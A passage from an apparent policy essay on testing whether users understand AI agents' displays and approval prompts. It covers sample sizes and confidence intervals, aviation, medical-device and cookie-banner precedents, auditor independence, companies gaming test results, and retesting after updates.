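User preference has the same weakness, and a company that relies on it can pick a display that makes errors harder to catch. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. People were better at spotting its errors when it showed similar meals, but they preferred and trusted the version that listed ingredients.

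*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) offers some evidence in favour of self-ratings, since it found that programmers who felt they understood their code also tended to score higher on questions about it. But a correlation doesn't show that people judge their own level correctly. If three users score 40%, 60% and 80% and rate themselves at 60%, 80% and 100%, the correlation is perfect and all three are overconfident. Ratings therefore can't count towards the pass mark, but they are still worth collecting because a display that people understand but hate won't last.

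### What 24 correct answers out of 30 can prove

Suppose the pass mark requires more than 70% of teachers to know which price the agent used and who qualifies for it. A tester asks 30 teachers, and 24 of them (80%) get it right. Another 30 teachers would probably give a slightly different result. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 61% to 92%. Because that range extends below 70%, the tester can report that 80% of this group understood but can't claim that more than 70% of all such teachers would.

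With 80 correct answers out of 100, the share is the same but the interval shrinks to about 71% to 87%. All of it is above 70%, so the tester can claim a pass, but with one fewer correct answer the interval would start just below 70%.

| Correct answers | Share | 95% interval | What the tester can claim about a 70% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 61% to 92% | Nothing either way |
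| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% | The display passes |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69.7% | The display fails |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% | The display passes |

These figures use the exact binomial method, and other common methods give slightly different ranges. With 30 people, 16 to 26 correct answers is inconclusive, and that range covers most of the results a mediocre display is likely to produce. With 100 people, the inconclusive range is 61 to 79.

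Small tests also often fail good products. If 80% of all teachers understand a display, it has only about a 12% chance of passing with 30 participants, compared with about 56% with 100 and roughly 90% with 200. At $16 an hour, paying participants for 200 half-hour sessions would cost $1,600, so a large developer has little excuse for testing only 30 people and presenting the result as encouraging.

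The developer should bear the risk of an inconclusive result, and can either pay for a larger test or improve the screen. But the tester must set the number of participants in the larger test in advance, because a company that keeps adding people until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by chance.

The calculation counts people rather than answers because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. In AgentGUI's study, eight participants gave more than 100 answers for each display, and a single participant's score of 50% affected the comparison. The interval also can't correct for recruiting the wrong people, so a test on 200 computer science teachers could produce a narrow but misleading interval.

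With a 70% pass mark, up to three teachers in ten could still be unaware of the condition. That may be tolerable for a small surcharge but not for a large payment. To support the stronger commitment proposed earlier, that nine out of ten users can name the condition, 96 of 100 participants would have to name it correctly.

### Cockpits, and tests on the wrong pilots

Since 2013, aviation has had a rule about whether people can understand automated equipment. Section 25.1302 of the American regulations (eCFR, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*) requires the company seeking approval to show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with the equipment, that the equipment behaves predictably, and that crews can intervene and manage their own errors.

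The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, gives guidance on meeting the rule in *AC 25.1302-1* (2013). It says displays for automated systems should let pilots tell what the system is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next, which is close to the checklist for agents. A company with a new way of managing displays should test it in a simulator or test flight rather than rely on a written analysis alone. The FAA also warns that a test without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too simple.

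None of this prevented the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots didn't face the many alerts that the real crews did. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't pass that finding on to the FAA.

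One lesson for agents is to test the whole situation rather than an isolated fault. A teacher who sees one prompt in a quiet room may notice the words "residents only", but might miss them among ten other notices on a school afternoon. Another lesson is that a company's own test can work well and still protect nobody if the company can keep the result to itself.

Later reforms addressed which pilots take part in evaluations. GAMA (2023), a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes and grouped them into 12 topics, including assumptions about crews, pilots' response times and representative pilots. According to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, the FAA must now include airline pilots of varying experience, from American and foreign carriers, when it evaluates the training that a new airliner requires. But GAMA's *Role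 and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, published in December 2025, found that guidance on testing designs still lacked detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots, even though the industry had had a rule about usable cockpits for more than a decade.

The requirement for predictable behaviour in the FAA's guidance doesn't cover "automatic systems" that need little or no human interaction, such as engine controllers. An agent developer could describe almost any product that way, so a rule for agents should apply whenever an agent acts on the user's behalf, however little attention the developer expects the user to give it.

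### Medical devices, and 15 users per group

Makers of medical devices have a more developed testing routine. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body. Some of the problems came from software defects and broken parts, and others from confusing screens. The international standard IEC 62366-1 now sets out how a manufacturer should identify dangerous mistakes users could make, design against them and test the result, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

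The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers test the final design on at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients, and that they normally not use their own employees. Participants carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, in realistic conditions and with no more training than real users would get. The manufacturer then has to investigate each error, partly by asking the participant what went wrong.

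This routine is good at finding problems. The guidance cites research in which groups of 15 found at least 90% of the problems in an interface. But 15 people can't show how common a problem is. If 14 of them succeed, the true success rate could be anything from about 68% to almost 100%.

The FDA doesn't use a percentage as a pass mark, and the FAA says it isn't feasible to set criteria for how often errors occur in its evaluations. This is a serious objection to the 70% mark, because a regulator that looked only at the percentage would miss that a rare error that kills a patient matters more than a common one that wastes a minute. But both agencies have specialists who read a company's explanation and can refuse approval. Nobody will do that for every update to a booking agent, and without a number a developer could explain away any result. It is best to set a pass mark for each important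 fact and also require a written explanation of every mistake that would have cost the user money or caused harm.

The main weakness of the FDA's system for this purpose is secrecy. The manufacturer runs the test or hires someone to do it, and the full report normally goes to the regulator rather than the public. A hospital comparing two pumps can't easily find out which one confused more nurses in testing.

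### Cookie banners, and rules that nobody checked

European privacy law requires consent for most tracking on websites, and since May 2018 it has defined valid consent more strictly. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five common consent tools. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions the researchers drew from the law, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance. In an experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Companies had a strong incentive to hide that button, and for a long time those that did faced few consequences.

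A button may also fail to work as labeled. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte et al., 2020) tested 560 websites in detail and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. It also found that 27 websites in a larger group of 1,426 recorded consent after the user had refused. People who test agents should therefore press the stop button and check that the agent stops.

Enforcement worked better when someone checked many sites at once and the penalty kept growing. The campaign group noyb used software to find faulty cookie banners and in 2021 sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies. Within a month, the companies had fixed 42% of the violations, although 82% of them hadn't fixed everything. At the end of that year, the French privacy regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. It gave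 each company three months to fix this, with a further penalty of €100,000 for every day of delay after that. Google introduced a "reject all" button in Europe in 2022.

People can have no idea what they have agreed to even when a consent banner is fully compliant, because compliance checks only count buttons and clicks. Automated checks would suit some duties for agents, such as including the price in an approval prompt and providing a stop control, but testing whether users understand would still require asking them questions.

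### Who should run the test

| Tester | Advantage | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Can test early designs and see all the records | Can choose easy tasks and hide bad results | Before every release |
| Paid auditor | Has testing skills and can get access by contract | Wants the developer's business next year | Regular tests, if the developer doesn't choose the auditor |
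| Public institute | Has legal authority and no product to sell | Has limited staff and more dangerous risks to study | Setting the method and investigating serious failures |
| Consumer organisation | Represents users and can buy products anonymously | Has little money and usually no access to logs | Surprise tests and public comparisons |

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that showed how much an auditor's source of income matters. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and many auditors falsely reported that pollution was just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a false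 pass, and the factories polluted less. Although this evidence comes from factories, an auditor who depends on an agent developer for repeat business faces the same temptation.

Agent developers should therefore pay into a fund that assigns auditors to test widely used agents regularly. A consumer organisation could also run surprise tests using the copied website, where it can see which tickets the agent chose without the developer's logs or permission. It would need logs for tasks inside a company's own systems, so auditors would do most of the testing of business agents.

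The public institutes that Feng and colleagues want to involve are better suited to writing the method than to testing 200 teachers every month. They could also keep a set of test websites secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

### Audit rules that stop short of the screen

Recent commitments to outside scrutiny of AI companies mostly concern risks other than users misunderstanding agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. Catastrophic risks are, roughly, risks of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A confusing approval prompt could contribute to such an incident, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test prompts on users.

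The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to reports by the Associated Press and Forbes. An auditor with a broad brief could examine what users see, but none of these measures requires it. The same month, Anthropic pledged in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. The essay is about the speed of AI development, so the evaluators will presumably concentrate on dangerous capabilities. If they have access to internal records, they might also be able to check whether a company tested a display on users and what it did with a bad result.

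### What should follow a failed test

| Consequence | How a company could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | Recognise the test website and show a fuller display there; repeat the test and publish the best result | Unannounced tests on new websites; advance registration and publication of every test |
| Condition in a purchase contract | Pass with one set of defaults and ship another | Name the tested version and settings in the contract; let the buyer withhold payment |
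| Liability for users' losses | Present a pass as proof that the user understood | Let the user show that this display or this situation was different |
| Fine | Treat it as a cost and delay through appeals | Scale it to sales and add a daily penalty until the fault is gone |

A company can greatly improve its chance of a high score by repeating a test. If 70% of teachers understand a display, the chance that at least 80 of 100 teachers will understand it in one test is less than 2%. A company that ran 20 tests would have more than a one-in-four chance of at least one such result. Registering tests in advance adds almost no burden and removes most of this advantage.

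Schools that buy as a group could start by requiring a registered test in their contract. The test would include at least 100 teachers and report separate results for runs that contain a mistake. Published scores would help buyers too small to negotiate, although some people will never look at them.

The standard for avoiding liability should be higher than the pass mark for sale. If a display passes at 80%, one teacher in five still misses the condition, and the developer shouldn't be able to escape liability to that teacher by citing the test. A fair rule would presume that the developer is responsible for losses from a condition that its display failed to convey, or that it never tested. Only strong results, such as 96 out of 100 users understanding the condition, should shift that presumption to the user. The developer would then have a reason to keep improving the display after it had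 passed.

Regulators should reserve fines for companies that hide results, cheat or leave a known fault in place. Fining companies for every failed test would discourage them from running difficult tests, which are the most informative. The cookie fines came more than three years after the law took effect, which is far too slow for an agent that changes every few weeks. A regulator could act sooner by requiring the developer to restore the last version that passed while it fixes the new one.

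### Retesting after an update

Testing 100 people after every font change would be wasteful, but with only a yearly test, a developer could pass in January and remove the price condition in February. The precedents suggest matching the amount of retesting to the change. The FAA accepts a statement that a feature is similar to one it has already approved, but warns that features approved separately can conflict when combined. The FDA lets manufacturers limit a new test to the tasks that a change affects.

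For agents, a developer should repeat the relevant part of the test when an update does any of the following:

- removes, shortens or moves information that the test covers
- changes an approval prompt, a default setting or the stop control
- replaces the model, or changes what the agent can do without asking.

The list should include a change of model, even if the screen looks identical, because the new model's output may include fewer of its assumptions. It should also include shortening a display. The FAA notes in its guidance that hiding information to reduce clutter can hide something pilots need. If a display does this automatically in certain emergencies, the FAA requires the company to show that the necessary information remains. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could still have shortened Claude Code's list of files, but only after checking what users no longer understood.

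The developer should compare each update with the last version it tested, not with the previous release, because many small changes can add up to a product that nobody has tested. The 737 MAX, for example, was a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967, and Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful late in development.

It is simpler to require the new screen to meet the original pass mark than to require proof that it is no worse than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, a tester would need about 290 people for each version. A smaller test would often find no significant difference, which the developer could then present as evidence that the new screen is no worse. The retest would need new participants and a new test website, since teachers who have already been caught out by the residents' price will look for it the next time.
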